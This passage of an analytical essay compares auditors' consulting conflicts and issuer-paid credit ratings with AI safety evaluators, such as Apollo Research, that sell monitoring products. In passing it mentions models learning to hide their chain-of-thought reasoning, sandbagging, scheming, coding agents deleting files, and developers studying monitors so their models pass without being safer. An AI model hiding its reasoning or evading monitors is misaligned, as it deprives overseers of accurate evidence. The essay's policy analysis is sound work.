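The study appeared in 2002, the year of the Act, and other researchers soon challenged it. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, repeated the accruals test but adjusted for each company's financial performance, because an unusually good or bad year can produce accruals that look like manipulation. After this adjustment, their results differed from the original ones. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts. Romano notes that several other reanalyses also failed to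 confirm the original finding.

Going-concern warnings give a more direct test, because auditors write them and clients don't want them. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between non-audit fees and an auditor's willingness to issue a warning, even after allowing for the possibility that fees and warnings influence each other. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link with non-audit fees, but it found that companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning.

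A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is stronger evidence that something went wrong. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, used detailed fees for each kind of service to compare companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. Restatements were no more common among companies that paid their auditors for information systems or internal auditing, the two services that Levitt failed to ban and Congress later banned. They were less common among companies that bought tax services, and more common only among those that bought unspecified services, which made up 4.6% of total fees.

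By 2005, Romano had counted 25 studies of whether non-audit services affect audit quality. Fifteen found no connection, one found no connection at the Big Five, and three found that the services improved audits. Five found that the services harmed audits, and one found harm only in some versions of its analysis. Romano concluded that Congress had legislated against a "nonproblem" and wanted companies to be free to opt out of the ban.

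A panel that the profession's own oversight board set up at the SEC's request reached a similar view. Its reviewers examined in detail 126 audits by the eight largest firms. In 37 of these, the auditor had also sold the client non-audit services other than tax work. The reviewers found no case in which this had harmed the audit, and they thought it had helped in about a quarter of the 37.

This is better evidence than most people would expect from the Enron story, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. If consulting had ruined one audit in fifty, a random sample of 37 would have missed the problem almost half the time. The statistical studies could also miss rare failures, because they measure averages over hundreds or thousands of companies, which a single failure like Enron barely changes. Forecasts and accruals are also noisy measures that could easily hide a small effect.

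Some of the researchers also had ties to the industry. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, and Palmrose held one named after PricewaterhouseCoopers. Palmrose also sat on the panel that reviewed the audits, and later joined another panel member in calling the SEC's rulemaking a failure of the regulatory process. These ties don't make the results wrong, and anyone with the public fee data could check many of the results. But the ties are still conflicts of interest, and AI safety researchers have similar ones.

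The evidence on whether auditors appeared independent is less favorable to consulting. Lim and Tan (2008), in *Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, describe two studies in which share prices responded less to surprising profit announcements from companies that paid their auditors high non-audit fees, which suggests that investors trusted those profits less. They interpreted the research available at the time as showing that consulting had some effect on how independent auditors appeared, but little or none on how independent they actually were. Investors may have overreacted, or they may have noticed something that the measures of audit quality didn't capture.

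### Can consulting improve an audit?

The argument for combining the two services is that an auditor learns about a client by working for it. Someone who has planned a company's taxes knows where it keeps its money and which transactions are unusual. Auditors call this knowledge spillover, and it could explain why companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements. Another explanation is that careful companies tend to buy these services and would have had fewer restatements anyway.

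A consultant can also improve what the auditor will check. Romano describes an auditor who installs an inventory control system for a client. If the system works, the accounts become more accurate. But if it has a flaw, the auditor has to find its own firm's mistake and admit it to the client who paid for the work. Both outcomes are plausible, and which is more likely probably depends on how good the firm is at consulting.

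Lim and Tan tested a version of this idea. They expected auditing firms that specialize in an industry to learn more from consulting and to have more reputation to protect. In 1,692 yearly observations of financially distressed companies, specialists were more likely to issue a going-concern warning when they sold the client more non-audit services. Warnings from non-specialists were not significantly related to the fees. Specialization also did not change the relationship between fees and discretionary accruals. Lim and Tan cite an earlier study of one accounting firm's billing records that cast doubt on whether knowledge from consulting carries over to audits.

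This is the best argument from accounting for AI research organizations selling products. A company whose monitor reads agents' actions every day probably knows more about how those agents fail than an evaluator who tests them twice a year. But the company can learn this without selling the monitor to the developer it assesses. Apollo, for example, can learn how Anthropic's models behave by selling its monitor to a bank that uses them.

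### Bias that auditors do not notice

In DeAngelo's model, an auditor knows that a report is false and decides whether signing it is worth the risk. But many auditors may never make that decision. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest gradually compromise professionals without their noticing.

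In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether merely being on one side distorts judgment. They gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms after Andersen's collapse. In one problem, a sporting goods chain sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all $1.28 million of the fees as income immediately. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an investor thinking of buying its shares.

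Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in the auditors' own valuations was weaker and not significant. The auditors had reason to be careful, since all of them had recently joined from Andersen after its conviction and the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". They also had no real client to please.

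A second experiment looked at the effect of money. The researchers recruited 112 people, mostly of student age, to act as buyers and sellers of a company or as their advisers. Each adviser gave a public opinion and then a private estimate of what the company was really worth. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average estimate of $17.6 million, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

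Some advisers received a fixed fee, some received a share of the gains, and some could hope for future business from the person they advised. The payment scheme made no significant difference to their private estimates, but with only 56 advisers across six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even advisers on a fixed fee were biased. If the same is true of AI evaluators, OpenAI's promise not to tie payment to results removes one temptation but does not reduce the evaluator's loyalty to its client.

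Unnoticed bias also weakens the case for punishment, because an auditor who sincerely believes a report is accurate has no reason to fear prosecution for it. Moore and colleagues concede that their participants faced no risk of a lawsuit, and that this risk might make real auditors more careful. They think the only complete remedy may be to remove the allegiance.

That conclusion goes further than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The auditors in the experiment became more lenient when they imagined the company as an ordinary audit client, with no consulting contract. Banning consulting would not remove this bias. The same bias would affect any evaluator that sees a developer as its client, even if the evaluator sells no products.

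### Attempts to separate the two businesses

In 2022 the leaders of EY, one of the Big Four, proposed making its consulting arm a separate company, which would have freed the consultants to work for EY's audit clients. They abandoned the plan in April 2023 after EY's American leaders refused to go ahead. One dispute was over how many tax specialists should stay with the auditors, who rely on them to check complicated accounts. Knowledge spillover therefore made the split harder, whatever its measured effect on audit quality.

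In 2020 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the Big Four to run their audit practices separately from the rest of their business by June 2024. Each practice has its own board with independent members, and its partners' pay is supposed to depend on the audit business and on audit quality. The separation gives an audit partner less personal reason to protect a consulting contract, but the firm still owns both businesses and gains from that contract.

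Apollo's plan for a separate product arm is closer to the British arrangement than to EY's. Apollo's separation is weaker in one respect, because the team that builds Watcher also tests developers' monitors.

The American system has stayed in place so far, despite opposition. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect audit firms, and to give its work to the SEC. The provision did not pass the Senate.

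### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI evaluator hired by a developer faces much the same pressures as an auditor. If the evaluator also sells the developer a monitoring tool, those pressures increase, as they do when an auditor sells consulting to a company it audits.

In DeAngelo's model, an evaluator has more reason to be honest if it also sells its product to other companies. Suppose a developer's testing contract is worth $8 million to an evaluator, which has five other developers as clients, each worth the same. If approving an unsafe AI model carries a 10% chance of discovery, the evaluator's expected loss is 10% of $40 million, or $4 million, which is less than the contract is worth. If the evaluator also has a $60 million business selling monitors to banks and hospitals, the expected loss rises to $10 million, which is enough to deter it. Selling the monitor to the developer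 under assessment would make that developer a more valuable client and so increase the incentive to approve an unsafe model.

The new customers improve the evaluator's incentives only if they would leave after a scandal. An audit firm's clients leave after one because they are paying for the firm's credibility. But a bank that uses a monitor to stop coding agents from deleting files might keep it if it works, even after learning that the monitor's maker had evaluated an unreleased model too leniently.

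People are also less likely to discover mistakes in AI evaluations than in audits. Auditors compare a company's books with detailed accounting standards, and a restatement or bankruptcy often exposes a bad audit within a few years. AI evaluators have no settled standard for how safe a model must be, and a model can pass a poor test without causing visible harm. Moore and colleagues chose accounting problems that the rules did not resolve. Most questions about the risk of a new model are at least that ambiguous, so unnoticed bias could be a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for auditors.

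Auditors and AI evaluators also differ in their legal liability. Reynolds and Francis calculated that if General Motors' share price fell by 10% and its shareholders sued the auditor for the whole loss, the claim would exceed any Big Five firm's annual worldwide revenue. That gives an auditor a strong reason to be strict with large clients. AI evaluators currently face little comparable liability, so the finding that auditors were toughest on their biggest clients may not apply to them.

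AI evaluators also have far fewer clients. Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian auditing standard that suggested no client should regularly provide more than 15% of an office's fees. An evaluator that relied on testing fees would need at least seven developers paying equal amounts to meet it, and there are barely that many at the frontier. Having so few developers also makes the accounting research hard to repeat. Frankel and colleagues needed more than 3,000 companies with published fees to detect an effect of 8%, and others then disputed that finding. Even if every developer disclosed what it paid its evaluators, nobody could find an effect of that size among a dozen companies. Researchers could much more easily repeat an experiment like the one with the 139 auditors, by giving evaluators the same test records and varying only who had supposedly hired them.

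Finally, AI assessment is mostly voluntary. When Congress banned auditors from selling certain services to their clients in 2002, those clients still had to buy audits, and other consultants could take over the banned work. An AI evaluator that had to give up its product might not survive on testing fees, and in most cases no law would require the developer to hire a replacement. A similar ban in AI could therefore reduce the number of assessments as well as the conflicts of interest.

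## What happened when credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers they rated?

Credit ratings are easier to check than audits, because a rating forecasts whether a borrower will repay, and over time the borrower either repays or defaults. Rating agencies also resemble AI evaluators in that the organization being assessed usually pays for the assessment, and many agencies sell it other services.

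### What a rating does, and who pays for it

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings run from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has already defaulted. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and lower ones are known as junk. Many pension and money market funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and the capital that banks and insurers must hold depends on the ratings of the bonds they own. A company rated just below investment grade therefore has fewer possible lenders than one rated a notch higher, even if their finances are nearly identical.

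Ratings affected prices before any regulation relied on them. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds, largely in line with public information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, investors demanded a higher return on it.

The agencies originally charged investors for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings. An issuer will pay for a rating that everyone else reads for free, because a good one lowers its borrowing costs. By 2008, S&P charged most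 corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500.

AI evaluations have the same economics. Once an evaluator publishes a report, readers have little reason to pay for it, and the developer has the most to gain from a good result. In any market for public assessments, those being assessed will probably end up paying unless a donor or government does. In finance, this arrangement is called issuer-pays.

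### When only Moody's charged issuers

For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterward, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

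When issuers began paying S&P, its ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase reduced the return investors demanded by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

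Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the same two switches to issuer payment, agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults. When they rated a company higher than investor-paid agencies did, it tended to earn higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives an agency access to private information.

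Both findings could be true, since S&P may have been too harsh when it had only public information. But better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, and it doesn't obviously explain why the increases were limited to bonds with higher fees or weaker issuers. The argument about access matters for AI, where outsiders know far less about an unreleased model than investors know about a listed company. But METR has obtained a good deal of access without charging, so payment is not the only way to get it.

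### Indian agencies that also sold consulting

The closest parallel to an AI evaluator that sells a monitor comes from India. In 2010 India's securities regulator ordered rating agencies to disclose how much each issuer paid them for services other than ratings, such as risk management advice, industry research and management consulting. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, matched these disclosures with ratings and defaults. S&P's parent company owned 67% of CRISIL, the biggest of the Indian agencies, and Moody's owned half of ICRA.

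The data cover 7,083 firms from 2010 to 2015, of which 473 bought other services from an agency that rated them. Each of the 26,760 observations is one agency's rating of one firm in one year, and 1,165 of them involve payments for other services.

After adjusting for industry, consulting clients had ratings about three notches higher than other firms. This gap exaggerates the effect of buying consulting, because stronger firms were far more likely to buy it. Clients accounted for 31% of the AAA ratings and less than 1% of those below investment grade.

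Baghai and Becker therefore compared ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. If CRISIL and ICRA both rate a cement maker, and only CRISIL sells it consulting, the cement maker's creditworthiness cannot explain a gap between the ratings because it affects both equally. They also adjusted for the possibility that one agency rated all firms more generously that year.

Agencies that sold consulting services to a firm rated it 0.3 notches higher, on average, than agencies that did not, roughly equivalent to an extra notch for three in ten clients. Firms that paid more also got higher ratings. The median payment was only 0.52 million rupees a year, or about $7,600 at the exchange rate in the paper, and it seems unlikely that an agency would knowingly risk its reputation for so little. The payments may instead indicate a closer relationship, with the kind of unnoticed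 bias that Moore and colleagues found among auditors. Payments from the previous year mattered at least as much as current ones, which fits that explanation.

The effect was larger where an extra notch was worth more. Baghai and Becker looked at firms on which the agencies disagreed and which another agency had rated just below AA− or BBB−, two cutoffs that Indian regulators and investors use. Among these firms, consulting clients were rated about one notch higher, enough to move a firm from BB+ to investment grade. Baghai and Becker warn that this estimate is less reliable because they selected the firms partly by their ratings. AI developers' safety policies also contain thresholds, above which a model needs stronger safeguards. If evaluators behave like the Indian agencies, developers' payments would influence evaluations most for models close to a threshold, and an average over all evaluations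 would understate the problem.

Consulting clients defaulted about one percentage point more often in the following year than other firms with the same rating, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. If the clients had deserved their higher ratings, either because the agency had learned good things about them that its rivals didn't know or because its advice had made them safer, they should have defaulted no more often than the other firms. The gap in default rates was about 12 points among firms below investment grade, but this estimate is very imprecise because it relies on fewer than 50 observations of consulting clients.

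The agencies may have favored their clients, or the clients may have learned from the consultants how to satisfy the agencies' models. Baghai and Becker cannot tell which. The second possibility could matter in AI, because a developer that buys a monitor from its evaluator can study what the evaluator's tools catch and miss. The developer's models might then pass the evaluator's tests without being any safer, even if the evaluator is impartial.

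The Indian agencies sold consulting through separate subsidiaries and had rules, called firewalls, meant to keep commercial relationships from influencing the analysts. Consulting clients still got higher ratings. This suggests that putting the product in a separate arm may not be enough to protect Apollo's evaluations.

Only 19% of the study's observations come from firms with more than one rating in a year, and only those firms can show a difference between agencies. A firm that cares unusually strongly about its rating might both buy consulting and argue harder with the analysts, so the consulting may not be the cause of a higher rating. Banks and other financial firms made up 40% of the observations with consulting, although the effect among other firms was still about a quarter of a notch. The disclosure rule may also have discouraged the most blatant favoritism, in which case the effect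 would be larger where fees are secret.

Most early studies of auditors found no comparable harm, and one likely reason is that it was harder to detect. Baghai and Becker could compare different agencies' ratings of the same company, then use defaults to see which ratings were too high. Audit researchers had no equivalent of defaults, and they could not make the same comparison because a company has only one auditor.

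For a fee, some agencies also tell a company how a planned merger or share repurchase would change its rating, and may later have to rate the result. Fitch, the third large agency, was considering this service in 2001 when its chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, warned that after guaranteeing a company an AAA rating "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began offering the service the next year. An AI evaluator would be in the same position if it advised a developer on which safeguards would be sufficient and then assessed them.

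### How honest raters can produce a biased rating

An issuer can also get an inflated rating without influencing any agency. In rating shopping, it asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the highest.

Suppose two honest evaluators score the same AI model for safety. Their errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ. The developer publishes only the higher score.

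The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The errors in the average cancel out over many models, so the developer's gain is half the average gap. The gap between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and its average size is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The published score is therefore too high by about 0.56σ on average, even though neither evaluator was biased and the developer published a genuine result.

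The gain grows with the number of evaluators. In the table, the model's true score is 60, the pass mark is 70, and each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Evaluators asked | Average of the highest score | Chance that at least one score passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 65.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 68.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 71.6 | 58% |

A reader who knew that the developer had asked five evaluators could subtract 11.6 points, but the confidential contracts common in AI can hide that number. The developer can also read evaluators' earlier work and hire whoever has been most lenient, without having to discard a report.

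Issuers gain from shopping for ratings only if agencies disagree. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, in an article for the economists' network CEPR, use this to explain why issuers rarely shopped for decades after they began paying for ratings. Agencies give simple bonds nearly identical ratings, so an issuer gains little by hiding one and does better to publish them all, which reassures investors. As securities become more complex, their ratings differ more, and beyond some point issuers do better to publish only the best one. Issuers may then prefer even more complex securities, because these give them a wider range of ratings to choose from.

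AI safety is already complex to evaluate. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that companies may "opinion-shop" for lax evaluators, and that AI audits are especially vulnerable to this because standards are unclear and evaluators apply their custom-made tools inconsistently.

Skreta and Veldkamp argue that shopping for ratings and payment by issuers can each bias ratings on its own, so fixing one would leave the other. A developer can still shop among evaluators that charge no fees. METR charged nothing for its 2026 joint assessment, yet a participating company could read its private report and then withdraw silently, much as an issuer can decline to publish a rating. OpenAI's promise to pay regardless of the result prevents the crudest form of shopping, in which the client pays only for a rating it likes, but OpenAI still chooses whom to hire. *Risk Sources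 and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving early access to auditors the developer did not select, and some proposals for finance would have a board assign raters to issuers.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so issuers of these bonds cannot easily shop for a better rating. The agencies can rate corporate bonds from companies' public accounts, but they needed private data to rate securities built from thousands of home loans. An issuer of those securities could prevent an unwelcome rating by withholding the data. An unreleased AI model resembles these mortgage securities, while a released one is more like a corporate bond, because anyone with access can test it and publish the result.

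Mortgage securities did much worse than their ratings implied. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage debts into layers with different levels of risk, defaulted significantly more often than corporate bonds with the same ratings.

Part of the cause may have been an honest mistake. The agencies had little historical data and seem to have underestimated how likely mortgages in different regions were to fail together. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that complexity alone would have made some ratings too high and others too low, so this explanation works only if many raters made the same mistake, which is quite possible when they use similar models. AI evaluators could also share a mistake if, for example, they all relied on a model's chain of thought and a new model had learned to hide its reasoning. Hiring more evaluators who used the same method would not expose the error, because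 they would all agree.

The conflicts of interest were also serious. Some agencies advised banks on how to structure a product to get a particular rating, then rated it themselves. In 2009 the SEC prohibited agencies from rating products they had helped design, though it can be hard to distinguish such advice from ordinary feedback. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, alleging that business relationships with investment banks had influenced its ratings. One internal S&P email in the case imagined a client's view of the arrangement as "the better the rating the more money we make". S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015.

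The issuer-pays model still has defenders. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) found that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. The agencies therefore got the order broadly right. But a fund that may buy only AAA securities needs to know how likely those are to default, not just that they are safer than BBB securities. Likewise, an AI evaluator could correctly rank five models from safest to most dangerous and still be wrong to pass all five.

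### Why a third agency made ratings worse

Becker and Milbourn tested whether more competition improves ratings, using the growth of Fitch, which was a minor agency until a new management team recapitalized it in 1989. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved as competition increased.

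The agencies' ratings became less useful as Fitch's market share grew. A typical increase in that share was associated with a one-notch higher rating for about one firm in five, or one in nine after stricter adjustments. Ratings also became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting defaults. Firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

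Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as they did elsewhere, so it seems unlikely that defaults in those industries were simply harder to predict. Shopping could not explain why the two older agencies raised their ratings, since they rated nearly every bond regardless. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so weakened its reason to protect that reputation. DeAngelo's account of auditors uses the same logic.

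Competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite a study finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one rater, and evidence that stock analysts do better with more competition. But investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Paid AI evaluators look more like rating agencies, because developers choose them and most of their judgments about severe risks won't be checked soon. More evaluators would ease the staff shortage, but if they all competed for the same few developers' contracts, each would have less to lose from being lenient.

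### A rival that investors paid

Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, charged investors, and its arrival had the opposite effect to Fitch's. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, before and after Egan-Jones began to cover each firm. According to CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study, published under the same title, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in a firm's credit risk. Markets also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades than before, which can indicate that the downgrades contained more news.

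S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones had rated a firm lower. If S&P had just been copying useful information, it should have responded to higher ratings too. Xia argues that public disagreement made S&P worry about its reputation, because investors could see who had warned them first.

AI evaluators that take no money from developers could have a similar effect on those that do. If METR or a government institute publishes a harsher assessment of the same model, an evaluator paid by the developer has to explain the difference. An independent evaluator might therefore improve far more assessments than it carries out. The comparison works best for models that are already public, because an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one, whereas Egan-Jones could rate a company without its help.

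Investors who pay for ratings also have an interest in the results. The SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know its clients' investment positions. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports an experiment, prompted by that case, in which ratings tended to favor the paying clients' positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to scrutinize the rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This would suit investors who wanted those yields but faced rules against holding low-rated bonds.

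More recent evidence doesn't favor either payment model. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that ratings from S&P, which is issuer-paid, were stricter and more accurate than those from the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones. Fitch, also issuer-paid, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but also reversed them more often. Differences between agencies may matter as much as who pays them.

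A bank choosing an AI model would want an accurate evaluation. But once it had built its customer service around that model, it might prefer a reassuring one, as an investor who already owns a bond may prefer not to see a downgrade. Brundage and colleagues include payment by business users among several alternatives to fees paid by developers, but admit that there is little evidence on how well most of them work.

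### Why AI evaluations are harder to check

Nearly everything known about bias in ratings depends on observing which companies default. Baghai and Becker had 706 observations in which a firm defaulted the following year. Without them, they could have shown that agencies rated consulting clients higher, but not that those ratings were too high. Researchers could similarly compare what AI evaluators with and without a product to sell conclude about the same model, but they would often have no way to tell which evaluator was right.

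An estimate of catastrophic risk may have no record to check it against. Suppose an evaluator estimates that each of ten models has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1%. The chance of no catastrophe in five years would be about 60%, compared with about 95% if the estimate were right. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence for the estimate, even though it was wrong by a factor of ten. An evaluator that exaggerated the risk tenfold would be just as hard to expose, which matters if it also sells products meant to reduce that risk.

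Ordinary AI failures are more like bond defaults, because agents delete files and leak data often enough for someone to compare an evaluator's warnings with what later happened to its clients' customers. That comparison would discourage careless work and might reveal favoritism toward clients who buy other products. It would show much less about how well the evaluator judges a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm.

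## Does product revenue change which AI risks an organization studies?

Unlike auditors and rating agencies, which have little choice about what they assess, AI safety organizations choose their own research questions. Product income could therefore influence their work before they test anything, by making some risks more profitable to study than others.

### How customers could steer research

Harrow, the invented company that sells a monitor for hidden mistakes, could neglect other risks without deciding to. Its first customers buy the monitor because coding agents have already cost them money. They ask for fixes, so Harrow hires engineers and sometimes borrows a researcher for a week. Harrow soon collects thousands of real examples of hidden mistakes from customers' logs. A researcher who wants to publish this year can use those examples, whereas a study of sandbagging would need new data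 and a developer's permission. The paper attracts more customers and job applicants interested in hidden mistakes. After a few years, hardly anyone at Harrow knows enough about sandbagging to argue for studying it.

Research that no customer pays for can shrink, or it can become a smaller share of a larger organization without shrinking. Suppose Harrow starts with ten staff, eight of whom study risks that no customer pays to prevent. Four years later it has 40 staff, and 12 study those risks. Their share has fallen from 80% to 30%, but their number has grown by half. Someone worried about those risks should prefer the larger Harrow, unless it hired people who would have studied the same risks elsewhere. If only four of the 40 studied those risks, the product would have displaced that research.

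A seller may also exaggerate the risk its product addresses. Harrow could do this without saying anything false, by publicizing the worst incident in its logs and leaving out how rare it was. Or it could campaign for a law requiring monitoring, which would bring in customers who never felt they needed it. The temptation to exaggerate is probably strongest for risks that customers don't notice, because a seller can't rely on their experience to create demand.

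### Which victims appear in cybersecurity reports

Cybersecurity firms publish free reports on hacking campaigns and sell more detailed reports and protection. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centers. They expected the firms to neglect attacks on civil society (activists, journalists and nonprofits) because these groups can seldom afford expensive protection.

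Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society, and it was the main subject of 22. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. By 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

A low share could mean that hackers rarely attack activists, so Maschmeyer and colleagues looked closely at APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Investigations of two of its phishing campaigns had found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one and 36% in the other, the second-largest group both times. Of 57 commercial reports on APT28, 15 (26%) mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. The 26% isn't directly comparable to the shares of targets, because one report can mention many kinds of victim. If activists and journalists were targets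 in most campaigns, most reports could have mentioned them.

Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that counting reports cannot show why firms left these victims out, and that independent centers have their own bias toward civil society. Deibert founded Citizen Lab, so he also had an interest in the result. Security firms may instead have left these victims out because they mostly see attacks on their own paying customers, but that would still be an effect of selling protection.

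The gap matters because scholars and officials often have no other source. Maschmeyer and colleagues think this incomplete picture helps explain why Russia's interference in the 2016 American election surprised so many experts. AI monitors could produce a similar gap. Apollo's planned risk reports will presumably describe coding agents at firms that use Watcher, so they could be very informative about those agents but contain nothing about, for example, a chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager.

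### Sponsors and topics in health research

Food companies sponsor academic research on obesity and diabetes, and they have an interest in which causes it examines. Fabbri and colleagues studied a set of projects sponsored by the industry. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that about 40% of these projects concerned a lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. The study was cross-sectional, meaning it looked at one period, so it cannot show whether the money changed anyone's topic. Companies may have chosen scientists who already studied exercise, but even then the money would have let those scientists do more of that research.

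Fabbri and colleagues also reviewed the wider literature on sponsorship in 2018. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of alcohol industry funding, cites their work for the finding that industry money can move whole fields toward commercially useful topics. Sponsors can also influence what a study compares. A 2006 overview of clinical trials found that most industry-funded trials compared a company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A seller of AI monitors could likewise publish many tests of its product without ever comparing it with a rival's.

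Other researchers have found no significant change in academic agendas from commercialization. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* criticizes the methods on both sides. Many of the studies relied on researchers' accounts of their own choices, and researchers may not notice outside influences. The studies also looked for direct links to companies, so they could miss unsponsored scientists who followed a field that sponsors had already changed.

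In one respect, product revenue should influence Apollo's research less than sponsorship influences sponsored science. A food company that sponsors research can choose which project to fund, but a bank that buys Watcher has no say over Apollo's next paper.

### Apollo's descriptions of itself

When Apollo Research was a nonprofit, it described its focus as testing whether AI systems could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving their users or designers. After it became a company, it wrote on its About page that it was building "AGI safety tools". In a later version of the page, it called the product "an AI security tool".

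The change in wording could be an early sign of drift, because "AGI safety" refers to the extreme risks that Apollo set out to reduce, while "security" is something most large companies already budget for. But in June 2026, when the About page still had the older wording, Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* already mentioned an "AI security product" and gave its purpose as ensuring that frontier models are aligned. Both versions of the About page also name scheming as a central danger.

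Companies often change their descriptions to suit customers, job applicants or a website redesign, so a different name for Watcher is very weak evidence of what Apollo's researchers work on.

### Hiring

Apollo's interest in monitoring began before it announced a product. In October 2025, three months before announcing the new company, Apollo wrote in a job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, that it was shifting more effort to monitoring because agents could work for increasingly long periods. That reason is technical, but the founders had considered selling a product since 2023 and by then were presumably preparing to become a company. The advertisement therefore doesn't show whether the technology or the business plan came first.

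In the same advertisement, Apollo told applicants that it wasn't hiring for interpretability, which the founders had listed in 2023 among their possible products. So Apollo had already moved away from interpretability while it was still a nonprofit.

In May 2026, Apollo Research was hiring for its new San Francisco office in scheming research, evaluations, software and monitoring, including a product engineer. Its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* position was still open in August. Even when Apollo advertised for a security engineer to work on Watcher, it described its scheming research first. These advertisements make it unlikely that Apollo has abandoned its original subject, but they don't show how many people are on each team. Apollo's staff list has a single category for "Monitoring & Product", so outsiders can't easily tell how many monitoring researchers work mainly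 on Watcher.

### Papers on scheming and on monitoring

Apollo's published research since May 2026 is divided fairly evenly. This partial count excludes product announcements and general posts about embedded evaluators.

| Month in 2026 | Scheming and its causes | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| May | | A research agenda |
| July | A case for outside review of training; a study of reward-seeking | A comparison of models as monitors; a study of monitoring prompts; tests of Anthropic's monitor |
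| October | Claims that developers should be able to make about scheming | Tests of OpenAI's monitor |
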